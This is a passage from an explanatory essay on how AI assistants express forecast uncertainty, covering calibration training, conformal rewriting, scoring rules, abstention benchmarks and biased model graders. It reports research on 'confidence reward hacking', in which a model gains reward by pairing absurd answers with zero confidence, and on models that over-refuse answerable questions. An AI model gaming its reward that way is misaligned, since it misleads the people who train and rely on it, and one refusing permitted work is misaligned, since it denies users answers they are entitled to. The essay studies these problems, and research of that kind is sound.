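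Research on communicating probabilities gives a reason to doubt the default. People tend to prefer words when giving a probability and numbers when receiving one, which Erev and Cohen called the "preference paradox" in *Verbal versus Numerical Probabilities* (1990). Words are easy to produce and commit the speaker to little, but the listener has to work out whether "probably" means 55% or 90%. When a user asks for a forecast, the assistant is the speaker, so a rule in favour of words suits the assistant rather than the user, who has to make the decision.

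Other evidence supports this. Mandel and Irwin found that people distinguished low probabilities from high ones better when given numbers than when given words alone. Liu and Cohan found that models don't use "perhaps" and "likely" differently enough for users to rely on the distinction.

There are still reasons not to put a number in every reply. Most people don't talk to their friends in percentages. A number can also suggest more evidence than there is, especially if it is as precise as 71.4%. And people who prefer numbers in general may not want one every time they ask a casual question.

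For an unknown user, a short verbal answer followed by a rounded number seems a reasonable compromise. The friend can stop at "Probably", and the shop owner can read on to "about 70 percent". If Mandel and Irwin's results apply here, the word doesn't help the shop owner understand the number.

### Training the confidence before the wording

A percentage helps the user only if it reflects what the model's evidence supports. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to report its confidence as a number and leaves the wording to a separate step. The aim is faithful calibration, which means the number should match the model's own confidence.

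The model first practises a format in which every sentence of an answer comes with a confidence score. Reinforcement learning then works as follows.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with a score for each sentence.
2. The researchers estimate the model's actual confidence in each sentence from how consistently its sampled answers agree.
3. Each answer earns a reward, mainly for scores that match this estimate. It also earns credit for being correct, for confidence that tracks accuracy and for following the format.
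4. The model predicts how many of its own scores were faithful, as a proportion.
5. Answers that beat the group's average for faithfulness get a further boost, which is larger if this prediction was accurate.

The fifth step is the new one. If $F$ is the true share of faithful scores in an answer and $\hat F$ is the share the model predicted, the accuracy of its self-assessment is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2.$$

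Training multiplies the answer's lead over the group's average faithfulness by $1 + Z$. Suppose two answers both lead by 0.2, and three of the four scores in each are faithful, so $F = 0.75$. The model predicted 0.75 for one answer, which makes $Z = 1$ and doubles the lead to 0.4. It predicted 0.25 for the other, which makes $Z = 0.75$ and raises the lead to 0.35. The model learns more from the answer whose faithfulness it predicted correctly. Since $Z$ is never negative, a bad self-assessment can't turn an above-average answer into a below-average one.

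The researchers trained each model on 2,000 factual questions. To choose them, they asked the model to rate how well its hedging matched its confidence on each candidate question, then took the 1,000 with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

In the last step, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the answer to include hedges. It receives the answer, suitable hedges for each score, and details such as the audience or preferred style. Developers can therefore change the style for a new audience without repeating the expensive training.

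Liu and colleagues tested the result on ten sets of questions. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1 with an improved version of Yona and colleagues' measure.

| Model | Faithfulness | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| With metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.84 | 41% |
| The same, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% |
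| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten in words | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5, with a special prompt | 0.61 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a special prompt | 0.70 | 78% |

"Untrained" here means without this extra training. After it, both small models reported their confidence more faithfully than the two much larger ones, but were wrong far more often. A user of the trained Llama model would get a wrong answer more than half the time, but would have a better idea of when to expect one.

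Ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement for Llama and none for Qwen, so the value of the self-assessment step varies a lot between models. The choice of questions mattered too. With randomly chosen training questions, Qwen still reached 0.76 for faithfulness but answered only 23% of questions correctly. Training on other kinds of material, such as maths problems, gave nearly the same faithfulness as training on the original factual questions.

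Human judges compared the rewritten answers with those from an earlier method that trains models on sentence templates. They preferred the rewritten answers 98% of the time for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for how well the hedging suited the context. The earlier method produced very repetitive hedges, which may explain the large margins.

This separation suits the bridge question, because the assistant can settle on 0.7 first and then word it for the friend, the shop owner or the reporter. But the second step doesn't infer which register to use, so somebody has to specify the audience.

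The tests covered question answering and reasoning, not forecasts, and applying the method to forecasts would take some care. An assistant with a credence of 0.7 may give the same answer every time. That consistency can make it look certain, and the training would then reward it for reporting 100 percent. The accuracy-based part of the confidence reward would counteract this, but only on questions whose outcomes are already known. Developers would do better to replace the consistency estimate with the model's stated probability, or to train directly on how past forecasts turned out.

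### Coarsening a claim until it is reliable

Another way to handle doubt is to make the claim less specific until it is likely enough to be true. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that produces sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate. Conformal rewriting applies this idea to sentences.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an assistant has predicted the opening dates of 99 bridges that are now open. The developers write each prediction at five levels of precision and count how many were true at each level.

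| Grain of the prediction | True, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| The day | 12 |
| The week | 38 |
| The month | 71 |
| A three-month period | 92 |
| The year | 99 |

Next they choose how reliable they want the claims to be. For 90% reliability with $n$ past cases, they need the finest grain at which at least

$$0.9 \times (n + 1) = 0.9 \times 100 = 90$$

of the predictions were true. That is the three-month period. (The extra 1 stands for the new bridge, which also has to fit in somewhere.) For 70% reliability they need 70, so the month is enough. The assistant can then tell one user "in June" and another "between June and August", from the same forecast.

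The guarantee is that at least 90% of such claims about new bridges will be true, however the assistant makes its predictions, provided the new bridges are like the old ones. It fails if something changes, as when a president threatens to block a bridge. It also holds only on average, so the assistant could be right almost every time about footbridges and much less often about border crossings.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a version for language models. It treats a vague claim as the set of specific answers that would make it true, so "mid-June" stands for June 12, June 14 and several other dates. If a specific answer isn't reliable enough, the method rewrites it as a claim that covers a larger set. In tests on facts rather than forecasts, the rewritten claims met the chosen level of accuracy, and the researchers also trained a model to do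 the rewriting itself.

Giving a coarser answer works for "When will it open?" but not for "Will it open by June?" The only coarser answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes or no", which is always true but useless. If an assistant has a credence of 0.7 that it will open by June but needs 90% reliability, it would have to abstain or give a later date, such as "It should be open by the end of September." The reporter might be happy with that, but the shop owner still wouldn't know the odds for June and would be better off hearing that they are 70%.

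Coarsening can therefore replace a hedge when a user needs a statement that will usually hold up, and an editor could check a track record of 90%. A user whose decision depends on a particular date still needs the probability.

### Long answers and quoted first lines

Layered answers are longer than some users need. The one above has about 30 words, and the friend needed only the first. The cost table lists this extra reading as 1 for the friend. With no cue, the layered answer remains the best choice unless that value rises above about 2.8. The best choice would then be the clarification request, which the friend would presumably like even less.

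But the annoyance adds up if the assistant gives a probability and a list of reasons after every remark in a long, casual chat. As the chat goes on, the assistant also learns more about the user. If ten messages have passed with no sign that the answers will inform a decision or reach another reader, the user may be so unlikely to want a defensible claim that a bare guess is the better reply. The assistant can still give the full answer when the user asks about the lease.

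A layered answer can also include too much, as when an assistant adds the weather, the history of the bridge and three general warnings about construction. The answer needs only a guess, a probability and the grounds for it. For the bridge, the grounds are the plan, the record of similar bridges and the remaining inspection, because the 0.7 is based on them.

The other complaint is more serious, because some users will copy only the first line. A layered answer that begins "Yes." then becomes a bare guess, with a possible loss of 20. "Probably." is safer, but a single word is easily dropped when someone repeats the answer as "The AI says it will open." Putting the number in the first sentence helps, as in "There's about a 70 percent chance it opens by June." The friend can still read that as "probably", and anyone who copies the sentence copies the uncertainty too.

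When there are signs that the user will quote the answer, the assistant can reverse the layered answer and put the sourced statement first: "The authority plans a June opening, and seven of ten similar bridges opened on time from this stage, so I'd put the chance at about 70 percent." Someone who quotes only the first part still has a true, sourced statement about the authority's plans. Suppose the loss from this order is 2 for users who want a best guess, because they have to wait for the answer, and 0.5 for everyone else. With no cue, the expected loss is 1.4, higher than the ordinary layered answer's 0.9. After the report cue, it is about 0.6, half that of the sourced claim.

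The shortened quotation can still mislead, because a reader may mistake the plan for a forecast. If the reporter has room for one sentence, the assistant could offer one that is hard to shorten: "The bridge has about a 70 percent chance of opening by June, judging by similar projects."

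## How scoring rules treat a guess, a forecast and a refusal

Whether "about 70 percent" earns a better mark than "Yes" or "I can't say" depends on the scoring rule, and each rule assumes that the user wanted a particular kind of answer. For "Will the bridge open by June?" and a credence of 0.7, the three replies have these average scores:

| Rule | "Yes" | "About 70%" | "I can't say" |
|---|---|---|---|
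| Accuracy only | 0.7 | 0.7 if it counts as "yes", otherwise 0 | 0 |
| One point off for an error | 0.4 | 0.4 if it counts as "yes", otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Three points off for an error | −0.2 | −0.2 if it counts as "yes", otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 if it counts as 50%, otherwise no score |

### Counting right answers

Accuracy-only scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. At a credence of 0.7, "Yes" therefore scores 0.7 on average and "I can't say" scores 0. Answering would still score higher on average at a credence of 0.01. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, abstaining is never the best reply under this scoring, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

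This is a reasonable way to score a best guess, but it has no way to score a probability. A grader can count "about 70 percent" as a "yes" or as no answer, so the assistant gains nothing by stating how confident it is and may lose the point.

Many of the tests that developers compete on work this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users' chats out of 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a bluff may score higher than "I don't know" there too.

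The scoring rule can change which model looks better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher. But if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

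When both models were instructed to always guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% to 20.2%. So o4-mini had led because it guessed more readily, like the bold respondents on a political quiz.

### A penalty for errors

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. At credence $p$, answering earns on average

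$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Answering is worthwhile only when the credence is above $t$, so $t$ is a confidence threshold.

At $t = 0.5$ an error loses 1 point, and "Yes" averages $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. At $t = 0.75$ an error loses 3 points, and "Yes" averages $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$, so the assistant should abstain. The shop owner's lease has the same payoffs in units of $10,000, so it breaks even at 0.75.

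Exams have long used such penalties. The SAT, an American college entrance test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. That corresponds to $t = 0.2$, which is also the chance that a blind guess is right, so random guessing earned nothing on average.

Students knew about the deduction, but researchers who penalised language models for errors mostly hadn't told them. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose putting a *confidence target* in the prompt. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and would state the points for a right answer, an error and "I don't know". They want developers to add this to established benchmarks, because a separate test of made-up facts would be only one score among many that reward guessing. (They give the penalty at 0.75 as 2 points, a slip that the 2026 version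 corrects to 3.)

Stating the threshold also makes comparisons between models fairer, because one model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores better when it happens to be high, and a bold one when it happens to be low.

Kalai and colleagues call that adjustment *behavioural calibration*: at each target, the model gives the most useful response in which it is at least that confident. An assistant with a credence of 0.7 should say "yes" at a target of 0.5 and "I don't know" at 0.75. A researcher could find the credence without asking for a number by raising the target in small steps until the assistant stops saying "yes". For "When will it open?", the assistant might instead change how precise its answer is. It could say "by June 15", with a credence of 0.45, at a target of 0.4, but would need to say "by the end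 of September" at 0.85.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is $(q - x)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a loss, so lower is better. A speaker with credence $p$ who states $q$ can expect to lose

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, so the speaker can't change it. The second is zero only when $q = p$, so speakers get the best expected score by stating their actual credence. Rules with this property are called *proper*. At a credence of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

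A scoring rule for probabilities suits a considered forecast, but it needs a number from everyone. If the grader turns "Yes" into 100%, a speaker who meant "probably" is penalized as if they had been certain. Turning "I can't say" into 50% treats a lack of evidence as an even chance. If the grader instead leaves abstentions out of the average, a forecaster can improve their average by skipping the hard questions.

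Small errors also take many outcomes to detect from the score. Stating 80% when the true probability is 70% worsens the score by only 0.01 on average, even though the higher figure would lead the shop owner to sign the lease. With questions like this one, that gap in score would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent outcomes.

If the speaker chooses both the answer and the confidence, the Brier score alone gives a perfect score to an answer that is certainly wrong, as long as the stated confidence is zero. When asked when the bridge will open, the speaker could say "In 1850, and I'm 0 percent sure" and incur no loss. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and found that it can arise when developers train models on realistic sets of questions.

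One remedy, which Tan and colleagues credit to Mehul Damani and colleagues, is to add a point for a right answer. With stated confidence $c$, a right answer then scores $1 - (1-c)^2$ and a wrong one scores $-c^2$. A speaker who honestly reports a probability $p$ of being right expects to score $p^2$. "By June 15, and I'm 45 percent sure" is therefore worth about 0.20, while the answer from 1850 is still worth 0. This ranking depends on how the added point and the Brier loss are weighted. If the loss counted double, the honest reply would be worth about −0.05, and the absurd one would again score higher.

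This combined rule is closely related to the confidence thresholds. Tan and colleagues prove that a weighted average of the penalty rules over all values of $t$ also rewards honest confidence. With weights of $2(1-t)$, the average is exactly the rule above:

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2.$$

A speaker who states a confidence of 0.7 in effect answers at every threshold below 0.7 and abstains at every threshold above it. The assistant therefore doesn't need to know each user's threshold. A user who only needs better-than-even odds can treat "about 70 percent" as a yes, and the shop owner can treat it as a reason to wait.

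### Whether models obey announced payoffs

Confidence targets are useful only if models respond to them. Researchers have tested this with factual questions, not forecasts, and the results differ by model and by the wording of the instructions.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. With a one-point penalty, announcing the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 improved less.

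But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. They had adjusted in the right direction, but not enough. With a three-point penalty, a negative score means that a model got fewer than 75% of the questions it attempted right.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This lowered every model's ordinary accuracy (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected it. But when the scoring rules were stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

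An older model, GPT-4o, had the opposite fault of abstaining too often. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,000 four-option questions and told it to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. They had measured its confidence beforehand from the probabilities it gave to the options, corrected for overconfidence. A model that followed the rule and had 80% confidence would be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to do either when the threshold was about 46%. By their fitted formula, this threshold would fall to about 28% at 70% confidence, so GPT-4o would often withhold answers the rule required.

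That caution may have been partly sensible. To abstain, GPT-4o had to choose an option described as seeking advice from a model that knows the answers, which sounds better than leaving the answer blank. The prompt's wording strongly affected another model, Gemma 3 27B. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

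In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model it would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. If $p$ is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, or $p > 0.7$. For the assistant in the bridge example, answering and abstaining would have the same expected score. The *I-CALM* prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the researchers asked for a best guess anyway, to see whether the model had abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

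On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions with no extra instructions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full I-CALM prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of its answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. This was better targeted than random abstention, but the answers it gave were right 64% of the time on average, which is still below the break-even point.

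When the payoffs changed, GPT-5 mini followed them only loosely. The false-answer rates below are for the answers it chose, and the break-even points are derived from the payoffs.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Answering pays above | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 42% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 45% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 43% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never | 29% |

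When the penalty for an error was 100 points, the model should have answered only if it was almost certain, yet its answers were wrong about as often as before. The large reward for abstaining had more effect, but the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right, even though abstaining always scored more. Zong and colleagues conclude that the abstention reward matters far more than the penalty.

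Removing the list of principles also raised the share of questions answered, from 56% to 68%, with the same payoffs. The list would have made no difference to a model that was only maximising its points. A developer who wants an assistant to be careful about a lease therefore can't assume that stating a large penalty will be enough.

### One number from a skewed forecast

When the user wants a quantity, a scoring rule also determines which number the assistant should give. Suppose inspectors find a crack in the bridge, and a user asks how many weeks the repair will take. The assistant assigns a 40% chance to one week, 30% to two weeks and 30% to ten weeks. The most likely value is one week, the median is two, and the mean is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4$.

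| Forecast | Chance of being exactly right | Average error in weeks | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.4 | 3.0 | 24.6 |
| 2 weeks | 0.3 | 2.8 | 19.6 |
| 4 weeks | 0 | 3.6 | 15.6 |

Each forecast scores best under one rule. "Four weeks" has the lowest expected squared error, even though the assistant thinks the repair can't take four weeks, because squaring makes the penalty for missing the ten-week case so large.

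The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that a request for "a forecast" is incomplete unless the person asking names the scoring function in advance or says which feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean, the median or another quantile. If they name a feature, the scoring function must match it. Someone who asks for medians but ranks forecasters by squared error will tend to favour those who ignored the request and gave means.

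The user may need a different number from all three. If underestimating the repair costs a shop three times as much per week as overestimating it, the best single estimate is the 75th percentile, which here is ten weeks. Its average cost is 6.0, compared with 7.2 for "four weeks" and 7.6 for "two weeks". The assistant can't work out the shop's costs from "How long will it take?", so "probably a week or two, but there's a 30 percent chance it takes ten" is a safer reply than any single number. If the form accepts only one number, the assistant can at least label it, for example as a median.

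### A ranking and a refusal

Published guidance for models often leaves the points out. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, for example, gives only an order, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call the short form of this (right, then no answer, then wrong) "vague". The longer form is too, as two sets of invented points that both respect its order show:

| Outcome | First set | Second set |
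|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −1 | −2.9 |
| Confident and wrong | −3 | −3 |

With the first set, at a credence of 0.7, a hedged "yes" scores $0.7 \times 0.8 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.26$, which beats abstaining (0) and a flat "yes" (−0.2). Hedging is the best choice at any credence between about 0.56 and 0.91. With the second set, the same hedged "yes" scores −0.8, and the assistant should abstain.

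Unlike accuracy-only scoring, the ranking includes a category for hedged guesses. But it can't distinguish "about 70 percent" from "about 95 percent" if both count as hedged, so it suits a best guess with an honest "probably" better than a considered forecast.

*RefusalBench* treats predictions more strictly. A model asked to predict next quarter's sales gets credit only for refusing. It must rely only on the supplied text, and it must answer requests for predictions, opinions and moral judgments with the same code, which marks questions the supplied facts can't settle objectively.

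This makes sense for a system that reports what is in a company's documents. If it answered "$10 million" and cited last quarter's accounts, a reader could easily think the accounts contained a projection. The user wants a defensible claim, and the supplied text is the only evidence allowed. The benchmark does allow some answers about the future. If the text describes a project as "very likely to succeed", the right answer to "Could the project succeed?" is yes, because the text already contains a forecast. By the same reasoning, a model could report that the bridge authority plans a June opening.

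Graders need rules they can apply consistently, and it is easier to check whether a response refuses all predictions than to judge which extrapolations are modest enough. One could still argue for a little more freedom even here, since the instructions permit common-sense inference and basic mathematics with the supplied facts, and "around $10 million, if nothing changes" is arguably both.

The convention would mislead outside that setting. A manager deciding how much stock to order needs a range for next quarter's sales, and a refusal leaves the manager to make the forecast alone. A general-purpose assistant trained with these marks could learn to say "I can't say" about the bridge despite having the record of ten similar ones.

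*RefusalBench* does test for excessive caution in other ways. In the benchmark's single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. But these figures can't show whether a model is too reluctant to forecast, because the benchmark counts a refused forecast as a success.

### What a threshold leaves out

A confidence threshold can make an assistant's claims more reliable, which is part of what a reporter needs, but the score depends only on whether each claim turns out to be true. A correct forecast of a June opening earns the same point whether it is based on ten comparable bridges or one headline. If the bridge opens in August, the forecast loses three points at $t = 0.75$ in either case, although an editor could defend the one based on ten bridges.

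Zong and colleagues give the example of someone injured in an accident who asks how long they have to file a complaint. A friend whose legal knowledge comes from television should say "I don't know", while one who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer. If both say "a year" and are right, a threshold rule gives them equal credit. To score the grounds for an answer, a grader would have to check them separately, for example by asking whether the reply names a source and whether the source supports it.

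The scoring rule also ignores how specific an answer is. At $t = 0.75$, "by the end of June" earns −0.2 on average. "By the end of September", with a credence of 0.9, earns $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, and "at some point", at 0.99, earns 0.96. The rule therefore favours the least informative answer, even though behavioural calibration calls for the most useful one that meets the target. Dorst and Mandelkern's guessing formula avoids this by rewarding informativeness. A grader could also set the level of detail in advance by asking about a particular date.

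The penalty is also the same for every error. If the assistant wrongly says "yes", the shop owner loses $30,000 on the lease. If it wrongly says "no", the owner waits, as they would after an abstention, and misses a gain of $10,000. The threshold rule deducts three points in both cases. At a credence of 0.7 in "yes", answering "no" scores −1.8 on average, far below abstaining, although both replies would lead this owner to wait.

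Kalai and colleagues recognise that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. In the later version they add that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. The assistant can sometimes work one out, for example when the owner gives the figures for the lease. If the user asks only "Will the bridge open by June?", the assistant has to choose a threshold for the user before answering "Yes" or "I can't say", whereas "about 70 percent" lets the user apply their own.

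## Grading when the question does not say what it asks for

Before anyone can apply a scoring rule to a written reply, a grader has to decide what the user wanted. Suppose two careful graders read four replies to "Will the bridge open by June?" One pictures a friend making conversation and the other pictures a reporter. With the invented losses used earlier to compare these replies, the graders would rank them like this:

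| Rank | Grader who pictures a friend | Grader who pictures a reporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare guess | Sourced claim |
| 2 | Layered answer | Clarification request |
| 3 | Clarification request | Layered answer |
| 4 | Sourced claim | Bare guess |

The two graders rank the four replies in exactly opposite orders, although neither has misread anything. Averaging the ranks doesn't help, because every reply gets 2.5 and all four look equally good. For an unknown user, however, the expected loss was 0.9 for the layered answer and 2.6 for the bare guess.

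Human graders often disagree for reasons like this. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies. Graders disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. About a fifth of the sampled disagreements involved a prompt that left the task unclear. Differences over the right length were more common, at 38% and 44%.

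In the first collection, a model grader picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided people and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. An ideal grader might call the divided pairs a tie. On another set of unclear prompts, the model grader gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings and 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification. That preference would often be right for the bridge question, unless the stakes are high enough to justify asking.

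### Marking down a hedge

Graders can also react to a hedge itself. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong, and made two versions of each, one expressing doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and one expressing certainty. Five models then graded all the versions against the correct answer, so the added words should have made no difference.

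Hedges made a large difference to some model graders. Of 844 right answers from GPT-4, GPT-4o marked 92.7% as right without hedges and 73.7% with them. On 156 wrong answers, its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 88.6% with hedges, because it was more likely to mark any hedged answer wrong. On the right answers, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, the smallest grader, fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly. Human graders hardly changed, scoring 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them on a sample of 100 answers.

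Some of the added hedges were strong. A grader might take "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but…" as declining to answer, which could explain part of the drop.

In another experiment, Llama 3 70B compared replies from GPT-4o with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's replies 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them. This is harder to call an error than marking a right answer wrong, because adding "I'm not sure" to a right answer makes it less useful, and a grader who has to pick the better reply can fairly take that into account.

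These graders are old now. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found a similar bias in another older model, Llama 70B, when it assessed job candidates' answers. Llama praised five of the 11 confident answers highly and rated none of the hedged ones as showing clear understanding, though their technical content was the same.

The evidence on newer graders concerns other biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that swapping the order of two answers hardly changed the verdicts of language models from 2026. Models built to return a probability for each option, without writing any text, were easier to sway. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical model of this kind from 99% to 42%. We can't assume from this evidence that current graders share GPT-4o's bias against hedges, or that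 they have lost it.

A bias like this would do more damage with forecasts than with facts. The graders in EMBER had an answer key, and some still marked hedged answers down. The bridge question has no answer key until June, so a grader biased against hedges could easily score "Yes, it'll open by June" above "Probably", even though the assistant's credence is 0.7.

### Arguing with the grader

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how easily model graders change their verdicts. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, carried out 14 grading tasks. Repeating a request or changing it trivially altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Challenging the verdicts for up to ten turns changed 25% to 71% of them when the challenges were scripted, and 62% to 91% when a persuader model adapted its arguments to the grader's replies. On tasks with known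 answers, most changes were for the worse.

Two of the tasks covered hedging in replies to political questions. The instructions defined hedging as opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats. Graders gave a yes-or-no label in one task and a score from 1 to 5 in the other. After a challenge, a score generally had to move by at least two points to count as changed.

| Test | Yes-or-no labels changed | Scores changed |
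|---|---|---|
| Same request again | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| "Are you sure?" | 11.9% | 12.9% |
| Claim that three reviewers disagree | 54.0% | 31.6% |
| Any of three persuader models | 64.0% | 71.9% |

When someone objected, graders changed verdicts that had looked stable. Across all the challenges, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its yes-or-no labels, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept only 12.5%.

Even the direction of the changes depended on the scale. With yes-or-no labels, 87.5% of changes were towards "hedged", compared with 27.8% towards more hedging on the five-point scale. The researchers suspect this is because a score can move gradually through the middle of a scale, which a yes-or-no label can't do. The grader's first verdicts may also matter, because each challenge argued for the opposite verdict.

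These percentages aren't error rates. The study deliberately used borderline cases, had no agreed labels for hedging and didn't test people in the same way. Most graders also never receive an objection. But the results are a reason not to treat a grader's consistency as evidence that its verdict is well grounded. Initial disagreement among the nine models was a better warning sign, since they tended to change their verdicts on the same cases that had split them. A researcher can check for such disagreement cheaply by using graders from several companies.

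Graders had instructions to score each reply on the five-point scale without considering the conversation before it. That makes sense for measuring how much a reply hedges, but it means graders can't judge whether the hedge was suitable. For example, "probably" would get the same score whether the user was the friend or the shop owner.

### What agreement leaves out

Researchers usually check their labels by having two people score the same replies. Some agreement is bound to happen by chance, so they often report *Cohen's kappa*,

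$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the raters agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater used each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, two raters labelled factual answers as correct, incorrect or abstained. They agreed on 92.5% of the 120 answers that both had scored, and kappa was 0.853. Chance agreement must therefore have been about 49%:

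$$\frac{0.925 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.853.$$

The raters' kappa was very good by the usual standards, but both raters had made the same mistake. Under the rubric, a reply that only asked for missing information was an abstention. The raters had labelled many of these replies as incorrect, including one that said "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" and asked for more context. In the sample they shared, both had labelled all 19 such replies as incorrect, so each mistake counted as an agreement and raised kappa.

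The researchers caught this before the final analysis. With an AI system's help, they reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained language of clarification or refusal and changed 247 labels to "abstained". Of these, 238 were for questions with a key detail missing. If all 238 had stayed "incorrect", the error rate on those questions would have been 68% instead of 52%, because the grading would have penalized models for asking a sensible question.

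The raters at first agreed poorly on the hedging labels, with a kappa of only 0.498. They reread the definitions and scored the hedging again, which their plan allowed them to do once. Kappa then reached 1.0 on 359 replies.

The second attempt was clearly more consistent, but raters can agree perfectly on a poor definition. Because these raters counted "likely" as plain wording, they would all group "It will likely open by June" with "It will open by June", which is no use to a shop owner. Kappa measures whether raters apply the same rule. Checking whether the rule is good requires comparing the labels with what the researchers meant to measure, as the review of the 468 replies did. Similarly, two graders who both picture a friend would agree about the bridge replies, but both would misgrade a reply written for the reporter.

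### Telling the grader who is asking

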